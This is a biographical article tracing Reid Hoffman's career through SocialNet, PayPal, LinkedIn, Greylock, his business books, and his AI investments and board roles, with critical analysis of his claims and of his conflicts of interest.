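# Reid Hoffman: his career from PayPal and LinkedIn to AI investor and author

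## Studies, SocialNet and PayPal, 1986 to 2002

Reid Hoffman (born 1967) is an American entrepreneur, investor and author who helped run the payments company PayPal and then co-founded LinkedIn, the networking site for professionals. He was also among the first donors to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later co-founded two AI companies. People listen to his views on AI because he has founded and funded companies that build it, so he also has a stake in its success.

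### Stanford and Oxford

Hoffman graduated from Stanford University in 1990 with a first degree in symbolic systems, a programme that Stanford had approved only in 1986. It combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy, psychology and mathematical logic to study how minds and machines use symbols, such as words or code, to represent the world and pass information on. An adviser asked Hoffman to list every course he wanted to take and then steered him to the programme, according to the Academy of Achievement's profile and interview, *Reid Hoffman*.

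Hoffman was interested in how people think, speak and understand one another. In a 2014 interview broadcast on VOA Learning English's *What It Takes*, he recalled moving towards philosophy because he had decided that nobody had very good models of any of this. In his first year, he had also read Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, about television's effect on public debate. In *Make everyone a hero (Part 2)*, an episode of his podcast *Masters of Scale*, he traced his later work to Postman's idea that a medium shapes the people who use it.

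At Stanford he also met Peter Thiel, later a co-founder of PayPal, in Professor Bratman's philosophy class. The two disagreed about politics from the start. According to Hoffman in The Daily Telegraph's *Meet the biggest tech billionaire you’ve never heard of*, Thiel's friends had told him to meet "this pinko commie", and Hoffman's friends had placed Thiel to the right of Attila the Hun. They clashed over Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen, host of the interview series Conversations with Tyler, asked Hoffman how the two men read Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. Hoffman thought Thiel would see a play about the magician Prospero as a self-creating individual, while he himself sees one about Prospero returning to society with what he has learned on the island.

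That is only Hoffman's version of Thiel's reading, but the quarrel it describes is real and has lasted for decades. The two still helped each other. Hoffman says the arguments made his thinking crisper, and in 1996 Thiel recommended him to the television debate programme *Firing Line*, which needed a technologist willing to defend government regulation of speech on the internet. Hoffman accepted on a narrow reading of the motion. Truth-in-advertising rules and liability laws already regulate speech, and he saw no reason to exempt the internet.

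By then he had gone to Wolfson College, Oxford, on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain. He earned a master's degree in philosophy there in 1993. He had planned to become a professor so that he could be a public intellectual who wrote about how people live together, but he changed his mind fairly quickly at Oxford. He told VOA Learning English that he was driven by "how to have an impact at scale", and academic philosophy reached too few people. Popular books might have reached more, but academics frowned on them.

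He took at least a year to think of an alternative, which was to treat software as another medium for ideas. "As opposed to writing essays, you're writing software," he said in Masters of Scale's *Make everyone a hero (Part 1)*. If the software had less influence than he hoped, it might still earn him enough to write books without needing a salary.

Hoffman told Cowen that philosophy stayed useful to him as a founder and investor for two reasons. It trains people to state a thesis clearly, and he advises entrepreneurs to write down what they believe the world is becoming, how they plan to bring that about and why they are unusually well placed to do it. It also taught him to work from a theory of human nature, meaning an explanation of why people would take up a product, although his first company had such a theory and still failed.

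### Apple, Fujitsu and SocialNet

Hoffman came back to California without a job. After he had stayed at his father's house for two weeks, his father suggested that he get a job while he researched the software business. Hoffman called his friends. One friend's roommate worked at Apple, in a group that designed how products looked and felt to users. Hoffman had too little engineering background for one kind of job there and no art training for the other, so the group gave him a contract to work on problems that fit neither. They also gave him a book on Photoshop, which he had never used.

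Hoffman worked at Apple from 1994 to 1996, eventually becoming a junior product manager on eWorld, an online service with email, news and bulletin boards. eWorld did not last, but rival services such as America Online were growing, and he had already decided to work on products that connected people online. He moved to the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu, which ran a virtual community called WorldsAway. He treated both jobs as training and hurried through them because investors were willing to back first-time founders of internet companies and he did not know how long that would last. He left Fujitsu in July 1997 and had funding for his own company by November.

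The company began as relationships.com, and Hoffman renamed it SocialNet when he decided to make it broader than a dating service. It was based on the theory that people get most of the meaning in their lives from other people. SocialNet would help each user find the right ten or twelve people to date, work with, share a flat with or join in some activity, and they would then meet in person. This was in 1997, when most people still took "social network" to mean their circle of friends.

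SocialNet tried to reach users through newspapers and magazines, which would offer the service to their readers. In a 2012 interview reprinted as *Expecting Chaos* (Lacy, 2022), Hoffman said that the first launch, with a newspaper in Phoenix, brought in six customers in a month. He thought calling random people from the phone book would have been a better use of his time. The experience taught him the lesson he has repeated most often about SocialNet, that a good product is not a strategy and a founder has to know from the first day how customers will find it.

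He made other mistakes. People had told him that a company should become profitable on its first round of investment, so he had no plan for what to prove to win a second. He also drew up an organisation chart and filled it with specialists who had five to ten years of experience in each function. He concluded that he should have hired generalists who learned fast, because a company in a new field is likely to change course.

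By about two-thirds of the way through, he could see most of this, but the investors, board and staff had all signed up to the original plan. He says the board believed that successful internet companies ran television advertisements and wanted SocialNet to run them too. He believed the opposite, and the board lost confidence in him. This is only his side of the dispute, but six customers in a month is good evidence that the newspaper plan had failed, whether or not television advertising would have worked.

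Accounts differ on how Hoffman's time at SocialNet ended. The Academy of Achievement profile says he folded the company in 2000 and returned the investors' original capital. Hoffman told Lacy that he left while SocialNet was still operating and offered to help it hire a new chief executive and raise more money. He also says the investors got their capital back. His account is more likely because it is more detailed and less flattering to him.

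### PayPal

While running SocialNet, Hoffman went for a walk with Thiel every two weeks and told him what he had just learned from hard experience. When Thiel and the engineer Max Levchin founded the company that became PayPal, they put Hoffman on its board. After SocialNet, Hoffman planned to start another company immediately, but Thiel talked him out of it. Thiel argued that PayPal had users but no business model and would probably be sold soon, so Hoffman could help for six to twelve months and then leave. Hoffman joined full-time in January 2000 and stayed for nearly three years.

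The product had already changed several times. Hoffman told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that it began as encryption for mobile devices, became cash on Palm Pilots (handheld organisers), then added an email payment service, and finally became the email service alone. The last version spread. A sender typed in an email address and an amount, and PayPal took the money from the sender's credit card, bank account or PayPal balance and credited it to the recipient. Anyone without an account received an email with a link for opening one and claiming the money. Every payment could therefore recruit a new user, a means of growth that SocialNet had lacked. The company reported in its *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report for 2001, that it had 12,000 users at the start of 2000 and 2.2 million accounts six months later.

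Growth of this kind was expensive because the service was free and PayPal paid the card fees. Investors had funded a plan to earn interest on the money users left in their accounts. Hoffman told Lacy that PayPal would lose about 3% each time somebody paid money in and earn about 3% a year on what stayed there. Money had to sit untouched for a year just to break even. He estimated that even a modest profit required an average stay of about three years, but people who use an account for payments don't leave their money there that long.

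Fraud made matters worse. PayPal had hired fast learners, as Hoffman now recommended, and none of them knew at first what a chargeback was (a card payment that the bank reverses after a complaint). Hoffman recalls that the company spent $12 million in August 2000. Over a weekend around Labor Day, he, Thiel and Levchin decided to make PayPal what they called a "master merchant". A shop that wants to accept credit cards normally opens its own account with a bank, but many small sellers could not get one. PayPal would hold the account, let small sellers accept cards through it and charge them a fee for each payment. They thought the fees might drive away every customer, but the company was going to run out of money anyway.

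Hoffman exaggerates slightly in his usual claim that PayPal had no revenue at this point. PayPal had started charging its busier recipients in June 2000 and took in $8.5 million in transaction and other fees that year. It also set aside $11.0 million for fraud and other transaction losses and spent $25.1 million on processing payments, so his description of a company close to collapse is fair. In 2001 it took in $101.1 million in fees.

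On the second day of that weekend, each of the three men described the company he would start if PayPal failed. Hoffman's idea was a public professional identity for everyone, which later became LinkedIn.

Sources disagree about his job titles. He arrived as chief operating officer. That spring PayPal was merging with X.com, Elon Musk's online bank, and in June 2000 Musk, by then chief executive of the combined company, reorganised its management and made Hoffman senior vice president for business development. STVP's *Reid Hoffman*, a short biography from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, gives his title as executive vice president. The Academy of Achievement profile combines that title with chief operating officer. He probably stopped being chief operating officer in mid-2000 and became executive vice president later.

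STVP lists his responsibilities at PayPal as business and corporate development, international business, government relations, and the company's links to banks and payment systems. He therefore handled PayPal's relations with the outside organisations that could shut it down, the most dangerous of which was the auction site eBay.

PayPal had not set out to serve eBay, and when eBay sellers first began using it, Hoffman told Cowen, people inside the company wanted to get them off the system until they realised that these were the customers. By 2001 online auctions accounted for most of the payments that PayPal's business customers received. eBay had bought a competing service, Billpoint, and could have banned PayPal from its site. Hoffman's first aim was to persuade eBay to leave PayPal running. He argued that buyers and sellers across the country relied on an independent service, and he made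 sure that eBay heard from those customers how loudly they would complain.

PayPal also had a technical trick for emailing auction winners a way to pay before eBay's own notice arrived, which Hoffman estimated on Masters of Scale worked in 80 to 90% of cases. When Cowen asked him for the underestimated cause of PayPal's success, Hoffman named eBay and said that without it PayPal "would have never succeeded".

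PayPal needed the card networks, Visa and Mastercard, but wanted to use them less. Cards funded 51.5% of its payment volume in 2001. Each card payment cost the company an average of 1.9% of the amount plus 15 cents, or about $1.11 on that year's average payment of about $51, while a transfer from a bank account cost 3 cents. PayPal pressed its users to link their bank accounts, and the share of volume that came from cards fell from 81% in the second quarter of 2000 to 52% at the end of 2001. Meanwhile, Hoffman had to keep the networks content. He regards his willingness to deal with institutions very unlike PayPal as his particular strength on the team.

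Regulators also had to decide whether PayPal was a bank. Hoffman argued that PayPal stored value much as a gift card does and made no loans. X.com had offered limited credit through a partner bank, but the merged company dropped banking in the second half of 2000. PayPal also placed customers' money in banks on their behalf, so that federal deposit insurance covered it. The regulators agreed to wait and see, but this was not approval, and in 2002 PayPal was still warning investors that its legal status was unclear.

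Thiel and Hoffman saw PayPal's purpose differently. Hoffman recalls that Thiel told him late one evening that he did not understand why Hoffman worked there, because the real mission was to free money from government control. Hoffman replied that the company had chosen to deal in dollars, that he was working at a master merchant, and that Thiel might want to think about which company he himself was working at.

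PayPal went public in February 2002. It had lost $107.8 million the year before on revenue of $104.8 million, although about $92 million of its costs were non-cash charges for past acquisitions and staff shares. eBay completed its $1.5 billion purchase of the company that autumn, in a deal Hoffman helped bring about.

Some of his colleagues later felt that PayPal could have grown bigger on its own. Hoffman told Lacy that they forget the risks. Profit from eBay users had stopped growing, and eBay badly wanted to replace PayPal. The only part of PayPal's business with growing profits was payments for online gambling, and American law was turning sharply against it after the attacks of September 2001 and the Patriot Act. He conceded that independence would have been better if PayPal could have found another way to grow. On the facts he describes, it had not found one, and selling to eBay was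 a reasonable way to remove its greatest threat.

### The PayPal alumni

The sale left Hoffman with enough money to live without a salary, and he started LinkedIn before the end of the year. Many of his colleagues left quickly too. *Fortune* profiled the group in 2007 as the "PayPal Mafia", and its members include Thiel, Musk, Levchin and the investor David Sacks. YouTube came out of the same network. Hoffman's explanation is that PayPal gathered many talented people during the slump after the dot-com crash and that eBay's early purchase then scattered them all at once. He gave this explanation on stage in December 2026, as reported in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

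Hoffman is a large donor to the Democrats, which now puts him in a political minority among the alumni. Thiel has funded Republicans who back Donald Trump. Hoffman said at the same event that he and Thiel had been having "massive political debates" since they were undergraduates.

Hoffman says the main lesson he took from PayPal was speed. He tells founders to ask whether they can make a decision right now and, if so, to make it. PayPal's history partly supports this. The company was burning $12 million a month and had little time to deliberate, but the same haste had led it into card payments before anyone there understood fraud. He put the point more carefully in 2019, while discussing his boyhood war games with Cowen. The skill, he said, lies in choosing when to move fast and when not to, and in being able to move very fast when it matters.

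## LinkedIn, Greylock and the business books, 2002 to 2017

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn with Allen Blue, Konstantin Guericke, Eric Ly and Jean-Luc Vaillant. Blue and Vaillant had worked at SocialNet, according to Vator's *When LinkedIn was young* (2016). Ly had founded and sold a software company, and Guericke came from marketing.

Sources disagree about LinkedIn's founding date. The Conversation's *LinkedIn at 20* gives 28 December 2002, and other accounts give 10 or 14 December. The Next Web (2013) gives 5 May 2003, but that is the day the site opened to the public. LinkedIn's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2011), filed before the company sold shares to the public, dates its incorporation to March 2003. The founders probably began work in December 2002, in Hoffman's apartment in Mountain View.

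Hoffman had described the idea behind LinkedIn, a public professional identity for everyone, during PayPal's crisis in 2000, and Guericke had wanted to build something similar since the 1990s. The two took weekly walks on which one proposed a business and the other tried to find its flaws. They rejected digital time capsules, online petitions and a site to memorialise the dead. Guericke said in the Mixergy interview *LinkedIn's Co-Founder On Why It Took Off* that they first asked how people would find the product, a problem SocialNet had failed to solve. Hoffman liked the LinkedIn idea enough to offer to pay to keep the site running for their own use if the business failed.

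### How the service worked

A new member filled in a profile, which needed only a current job title and employer, and invited colleagues to connect. A connection was made only if the other person accepted, and it worked in both directions. Hoffman explained this rule to early users in 2003 on *LinkedIn*, a page on Joi Ito's wiki. He was worried about people who would use others' networks without offering their own.

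Members could then search for people by job title or industry and ask for an introduction. In the wiki's example, Jennifer needs a communications director and her search turns up George, whom she does not know. She writes a request and asks her contact Duc to forward it. Duc sends it to his friend Alice, who sends it to George, her former employee. If George agrees to talk, he and Jennifer continue by email.

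LinkedIn at first allowed four steps, or degrees, between users and later cut the limit to three. According to Xconomy's *LinkedIn* (2012), a review of Hoffman's first book, he explained in the book that he stopped at three because everybody in the chain should know the person at one end or the other. If George reaches Jennifer through Alice and Duc, Alice can vouch for George and Duc can vouch for Jennifer. A fourth step would add somebody in the middle who knew neither George nor Jennifer.

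The chain also kept out spam, because people were reluctant to forward a bad proposal that would reflect on them. LinkedIn hid the names along the route, partly so that members would not be pestered for access to their best contacts and partly, Hoffman admitted, because it might one day charge for the route. The founders also left out photographs. Hoffman had heard from several people that men were using a rival site, Ryze, to look for dates, and he wanted LinkedIn to be clearly about work.

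### Slow growth

People had little reason to join LinkedIn until many others had. The founders invited about 350 contacts and telephoned those who did not respond. Some had forgotten, which gave the founders the idea of automatic reminders. Membership reached about 4,500 by the end of the first month, but sign-ups then became so slow that Hoffman told the team "if we don't solve this, we're dead", according to Business Insider's *WHERE ARE THEY NOW?* LinkedIn solved the problem by letting people upload their email address books and see which of their contacts were already members.

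An early engineer recalls in Coding VC's *15 Short Stories About LinkedIn's Early Days* that the team also tested different invitations. Some had paragraphs explaining social networking, the benefits of joining and the honour of being asked, but a single line saying that the sender would like to add you to their network easily beat them all.

LinkedIn needed nearly 500 days to reach one million members, in August 2004. By the second half of 2010 it was adding a million about every ten days. In a class action filed in 2013, the court found that members had agreed to let LinkedIn email invitations to their contacts, but not the two reminders that followed. LinkedIn settled for $13 million in 2015.

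### Selling a network without revenue

Hoffman paid for the launch himself. He and Lee Hower, an early member of the team, then sought venture capital. Hower (2011), in *How LinkedIn first raised money (and endured rejection)*, recalled approaching at least 25 firms over four or five months. Some investors still thought consumer internet companies were a waste of money. One firm grilled Hoffman about whether he had any drive left after PayPal. Sequoia Capital finally led a $4.7 million investment in November 2003, and Thiel was among the individuals who also put in money.

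By August 2004 most of that was gone, and Hoffman was asking for another $10 million. The slides he used, LinkedIn's *Series B* (2004), show how he argued for a company with no revenue. He compared three successful internet companies with older businesses that did the same job without a network:

| Company | What it learned from its network | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | A seller's reputation, from past transactions | Classified ads that relied on the seller's own claims |
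| PayPal | Signs of fraud, from payments between users | Banks that looked at each customer separately |
| Google | A page's importance, from links to it | Search engines that judged each page separately |

LinkedIn would do the same for people. A CV contains only what its owner chooses to claim, while a network also shows who knows that person and might vouch for them. None of the three companies charged for the network itself. Google, for example, gave away search results and sold the advertisements beside them. LinkedIn would also stay free, and would make money from search advertising, job listings at $79 each and subscriptions at $5.95 a month.

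Hoffman had some evidence of demand. LinkedIn had more than 930,000 users, was gaining 29,000 a week and had beaten the growth forecast it gave its first investors. According to the slides, its share of professional networking had risen from 54% to 73% in six months, although the figures for rivals were LinkedIn's own estimates. Friendster, a social network that Hoffman placed in a different market, had about 10.5 million users.

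One of his comparisons was misleading. The slides said that PayPal "waited until 4 million registered users before turning on revenue", as though this had been a plan. But PayPal had begun charging at about 2.2 million accounts, and it added card fees because it was running out of money.

Hoffman published the slides in 2013 with a commentary, *Pitch Advice for Entrepreneurs*. In it he called the pitch's central claim "ultimately unprovable" and said the network had no value to its first 500,000 or so members. He had expected curiosity and invitations to bring membership to a million, when the network would become useful. He also regretted leaving out the risks and listing three sources of revenue, which investors tend to read as a lack of focus. He had opened with search advertising because investors understood Google, but LinkedIn never launched that product.

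The venture capital firm Greylock made an offer the day after Hoffman's pitch, partly because another firm had already made one. Greylock partner David Sze had written in an internal memo that the hard work of gathering users was "almost fully behind them already". Sze (2013) admitted how wrong that was in *Why we invested in LinkedIn nine years ago*. He was right about the investment, though, as Greylock paid roughly $0.60 a share and LinkedIn went public at $45 a share seven years later.

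### Recruiters, subscriptions and advertising

LinkedIn had first planned to make money by charging about $5 for each introduction. It kept postponing the fee for fear of discouraging use and finally dropped it. It began selling job listings in 2005, but with one or two million members worldwide it had few candidates to offer. The early engineer gives the example of an employer looking for a programmer in Portland, Oregon, where LinkedIn had two in the area and seven more elsewhere in the state.

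Subscriptions did better than Hoffman expected, and recruiters turned out to be the main customers. They could search the profiles of people who were not looking for a job and would never have answered an advertisement. Members filled in their profiles for free because a good one helped their careers, and employers paid for better tools to search those profiles.

LinkedIn had its first profitable month in March 2006 and passed 70 million members by June 2010. Its registration statement shows that it did not stay profitable throughout:

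| Period | Registered members at the end | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 16.7 million | $32.5 million | $0.3 million profit |
| 2008 | 32.3 million | $78.8 million | $4.5 million loss |
| 2009 | 55.1 million | $120.1 million | $4.0 million loss |
| January to September 2010 | 80.6 million | $161.4 million | $10.1 million profit |

The losses came from expansion. In 2008 LinkedIn more than doubled its spending on product development and more than tripled it on sales and marketing. Revenue also shifted from subscriptions to hiring products. According to Fortune's *LinkedIn to 4 billion* (2011), subscriptions brought in 45% of revenue in 2008 and hiring products 22%. By the time of the share listing, hiring products brought in 49%, advertising 30% and subscriptions 21%. Hiring made LinkedIn a large business, though Hoffman had told investors in 2004 that it was "not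 only about jobs".

### New chief executives, the listing and the sale

Hoffman handed the chief executive's job to Dan Nye in February 2007 and became chairman and president. He returned to the job briefly after Nye left, then passed it in 2009 to Jeff Weiner, a former Yahoo executive who held it for 11 years. Hoffman stayed on as executive chairman.

LinkedIn listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 May 2011. The shares started at $45 and closed the day at $94.25, which made Hoffman's stake worth about $2.34 billion. He told Lacy that the listing was more a relief than a celebration: "It was like, 'OK, anyone got morphine?'"

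The share price was far above that by early 2016, but in February it fell 43.6% in one day, to $108.38, after a disappointing earnings report. In June Microsoft agreed to buy LinkedIn for $26.2 billion, or $196 a share, about 80% more than the February price. It completed the purchase in December, and Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the following March.

Microsoft has let LinkedIn operate largely on its own. As of 2026, LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered members, although many members of such sites rarely use them. Its revenue for Microsoft's 2026 financial year was about $19.8 billion, three-quarters of what Microsoft paid for the company. Daniel Shapero became LinkedIn's chief executive in April 2026. In July, the site let users report posts that look like "AI slop", meaning low-quality material written by AI.

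### Angel investor and Greylock partner

Hoffman also invested his own money in very young companies, as an angel investor. By 2004 he had invested in Friendster and the blogging company Six Apart, among others. That year he arranged the first meeting between Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook. The meeting led to Thiel's $500,000 investment, Facebook's first from outside the company, and Hoffman put in a smaller sum. He later backed the games company Zynga and sat on its board from 2008 to 2014. Zynga, LinkedIn, the music service Pandora and the discount site Groupon all went public in 2011, and Lacy wrote that Hoffman was the only Silicon Valley investor with a stake in all four.

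Hoffman became a partner at Greylock in 2009 while still chairing LinkedIn. He estimates that a typical partner sees about 5,000 proposals a year, looks closely at 600 to 800 and makes at most two investments. He looks for ideas that are "contrarian and right", meaning ideas that most investors wrongly reject. Sze says Greylock's partners tended to disagree about the investments that turned out best, including LinkedIn.

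Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, was an idea of this kind. Many investors doubted that people would let strangers sleep in their homes. Hoffman led its first large round of venture capital in 2010. He has recalled that Sze was sceptical and told him every investor needs a deal to fail on. Since LinkedIn, Hoffman had looked for services with a network effect, which become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Airbnb had one because more hosts attract more guests, who in turn attract more hosts. In 2014 he also led Greylock's investment in Xapo, which stored customers' bitcoin.

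### The business books

In *The Start-Up of You* (2012), Hoffman and Ben Casnocha argue that people should manage their careers as founders manage young companies, by continuing to learn, taking sensible risks and changing plans when circumstances change. They also advise readers to have a few close allies and many looser acquaintances. Close friends tend to hear about the same opportunities, so news of an unexpected one usually comes from an acquaintance.

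*The Alliance* (2014), by the same two authors and Chris Yeh, applies similar thinking to employers. Companies can no longer honestly promise a job for life, but treating staff as temporary contractors destroys loyalty. The authors propose that manager and employee agree on a "tour of duty", a project lasting a few years that benefits the company and advances the employee's career. Both sides can then be open about the fact that the employee may leave.

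Hoffman taught a Stanford class on fast-growing companies in 2015, and in May 2017 he began hosting *Masters of Scale*, a podcast in which he interviews founders and other leaders about how organisations grow. Guests have included Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and Reed Hastings of Netflix. The podcast is a good source for founders' own accounts of their decisions, but Hoffman is not a neutral interviewer when he has invested in the guest's company.

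### Blitzscaling

The class led to *Blitzscaling* (2018), which Hoffman wrote with Yeh. Blitzscaling is his name for putting speed of growth ahead of efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain. A company that blitzscales spends heavily before it knows the business works, instead of testing its product cheaply first as companies normally do, and accepts that it will waste money and make mistakes.

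The argument for doing this starts from network effects. Where they are strong, the first company to become large will attract most of the remaining users, along with the best staff and the most investment. Rivals may never catch up, even with a better product. Arriving second can therefore do a company more harm than wasting money, so it is rational to accept waste in order to grow faster.

The book therefore recommends the strategy only when the market is very large, the company can reach customers cheaply, and each sale leaves a high profit margin to pay for the growth. People must also want the product, or the company will only lose money faster. Managers have to tolerate disorder, hire people who suit the current stage and leave lesser problems unsolved. They should also release products early enough to be embarrassed by them. LinkedIn had done this itself, according to Guericke, who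 says the founders planned three main features and launched with about one and a half.

The book's opening example is Airbnb. In 2011 the Samwer brothers, German investors known for copying American websites, launched a rival called Wimdu with $90 million and hundreds of employees, when Airbnb had about 40. Hoffman advised Chesky to compete in Europe rather than buy Wimdu. Airbnb raised more money, quickly opened offices abroad and beat Wimdu, which closed in 2018.

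Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher who popularised the term "Web 2.0", criticised the book in a 2019 essay for *Quartz*. He argued that it draws its lessons from the winners and overlooks companies that followed the same strategy and failed. He also objected to the effect of cheap capital on competition. Uber and Lyft sold rides below cost, so investors, more than customers, decided which companies survived, and a competitor that had to cover its costs stood little chance.

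Hoffman answers this kind of criticism in the book. He and Yeh say that most companies should not blitzscale, and that it makes sense only where speed decides who wins. They also distinguish risks that threaten only the company from those that could harm society, and say a responsible company must deal with the second kind even if that slows it down.

This answers O'Reilly only in part. A founder has to judge in advance whether speed will decide the market, and having investors' money makes it tempting to conclude that it will. That judgement can easily be wrong, as in ride-hailing, where passengers and drivers can keep both apps on their phones and switch between them with little effort. LinkedIn had a much stronger case for getting there first, because members who leave give up a network built over years.

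Yet LinkedIn itself spent less than $4 million to reach 930,000 users, and Hoffman delayed charging by a year so that the network could grow. The technology site Thurrott quoted him as saying, when he looked back on LinkedIn's success under Microsoft, that "the less exciting turtle does win the race sometimes". LinkedIn is good evidence for building a network before seeking revenue, but much weaker evidence for spending heavily to do it.

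## AI investor, founder and director, 2015 to 2026

Hoffman came to AI as a donor, and was among the first to give money to OpenAI. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) safe and useful to humanity. Its founders included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time. Donors to a nonprofit own no part of it, so Hoffman could expect no financial return.

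As he became a large investor in AI, he also paid for research on its effects on society. He backed the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a joint venture of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. At Stanford he joined the board of the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and launched its Hoffman-Yee grants, named for him and his wife. The grants support interdisciplinary teams that study AI's effects on people or design AI to extend human abilities.

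### OpenAI's capped-profit company

After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the laboratory received less money than it had expected. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company to attract investors. Investors could earn a return up to a set limit, and profits above it would go to the nonprofit, as the broadcaster NECN explained. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.

Hoffman led the investment in the new company through his family foundation and joined the nonprofit's board. A foundation has to use its gains for charity, so he stood to profit less personally than he would from an ordinary investment. But he was now both an investor in the company and one of the directors who had to hold it to the nonprofit's mission.

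Musk later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that Altman had taken his donations for a nonprofit and turned it into a business with Microsoft's help. At the 2026 trial, his lawyers relied on a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Scott testified that he had been thinking of his friend Hoffman, not Musk, according to the technology site GeekWire. Over dinner with Altman later that year, Scott learned that Hoffman supported the plans and was investing in the new company and joining the board.

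Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, as Greylock was investing in more AI companies, including some that built on OpenAI's products. He added that OpenAI had always monitored his involvement for such conflicts, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*.

Altman insisted that Hoffman leave OpenAI's board, and Hoffman was privately unhappy about it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023). Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. Their account is compatible with the other explanation, a conflict of interest, because Hoffman did have a serious one. A year earlier he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a rival chatbot, and he had stayed on OpenAI's board in the meantime.

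OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six in the months after Hoffman left. In November 2023, four of the six removed Altman as chief executive, though he was back within days. Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop them.

### Inflection AI

Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and was working with Hoffman at Greylock, which helped set up the new company.

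Inflection's product was Pi, a personal assistant chatbot. The company trained its own large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text, instead of paying to use OpenAI's. This was expensive. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to the reference article *Inflection AI*. It raised more than $1.5 billion in all, from backers including Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates and Hoffman himself.

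Pi quickly attracted millions of monthly users. Yet by the autumn of 2023 Hoffman and Suleyman were discussing the company's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). Inflection had raised money as fast as *Blitzscaling* recommends, but it lacked the network effect that the book's argument depends on. Pi's users gained little from one another and could easily switch to ChatGPT.

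In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. It also paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. Hoffman stayed on its board.

Hoffman called it a good day for everyone involved in Inflection. A person familiar with the deal said investors would be "made whole", meaning they would get their money back, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Inflection used the licence fee to repay them. But $650 million is less than half of what it had raised, so repaying everybody in full would have required other money, such as unspent cash. Even full repayment was a modest result for those who had invested at a $4 billion valuation nine months earlier.

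The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the deal counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The regulator decided that it did, but cleared the deal in September 2024 because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

### On Microsoft's board

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in March 2017. In the 2024 financial year he earned the standard $360,000 for the role and took all of it in deferred shares. He sat on one committee, which covered environmental, social and public policy matters. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024, the committee's duties included oversight of responsible AI, competition law and the company's political spending.

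In June 2026, Hoffman was asked in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match* what stood out from his time on Microsoft's board. He named the LinkedIn deal, the purchase of the code-sharing site GitHub and his help in building trust between Microsoft and OpenAI. LinkedIn is an odd choice, since he was on the selling side and joined the board only afterwards. He said GitHub had looked expensive for its revenue but gave Microsoft an important position in AI-assisted programming.

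His work connecting Microsoft and OpenAI was probably his most distinctive contribution, but it also created a conflict of interest, because he was a director of both for about four years. In June 2019, Scott and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. They argued that Google was ahead in the computing systems used to train AI, and that Microsoft needed a demanding customer to show it what to build. The board agreed. Microsoft committed another $10 billion in early 2023, shortly before Hoffman left OpenAI's board.

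Microsoft and OpenAI had opposing interests when they negotiated these terms. Under the 2023 agreement, for example, Microsoft would reportedly receive a share of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. A larger share would have helped Microsoft at OpenAI's expense, and Hoffman owed a duty to both.

Directors usually disclose such a conflict and recuse themselves, which means leaving the room for the discussion and not voting. The trial testimony GeekWire reported does not establish whether Hoffman did so when Microsoft's board approved the 2019 investment.

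The evidence is much better for Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Hoffman was a Microsoft director and also a co-founder, director and investor at Inflection. Microsoft told shareholders that he took no part in the board or committee meetings that reviewed and approved the deal. It also disclosed that Greylock and Reprogrammed Interchange, another investment entity linked to Hoffman, had each held less than 10% of Inflection.

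Recusal did not resolve all of Hoffman's conflicts of interest. Before the deal, he had spent two years on Microsoft's board while his own company competed with Microsoft's AI products. He was also a director of Tome, a Greylock-backed company whose presentation software competed with PowerPoint. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, asked corporate governance specialists about these overlaps. Nell Minow, of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, said sitting out particular votes was unlikely to be enough because AI affected every part of Microsoft's strategy. Charles Elson of the University of Delaware said directors cannot compete with the company on whose board they sit.

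David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies often invite such people onto their boards because they know the industry well. The company then has to decide whether it trusts them with what they learn. Hoffman helped Microsoft in its dealings with OpenAI, which supports Berger's point. Minow's objection is still stronger in Inflection's case, because a director who leaves the room for one vote still remembers what he heard about Microsoft's AI plans in other meetings.

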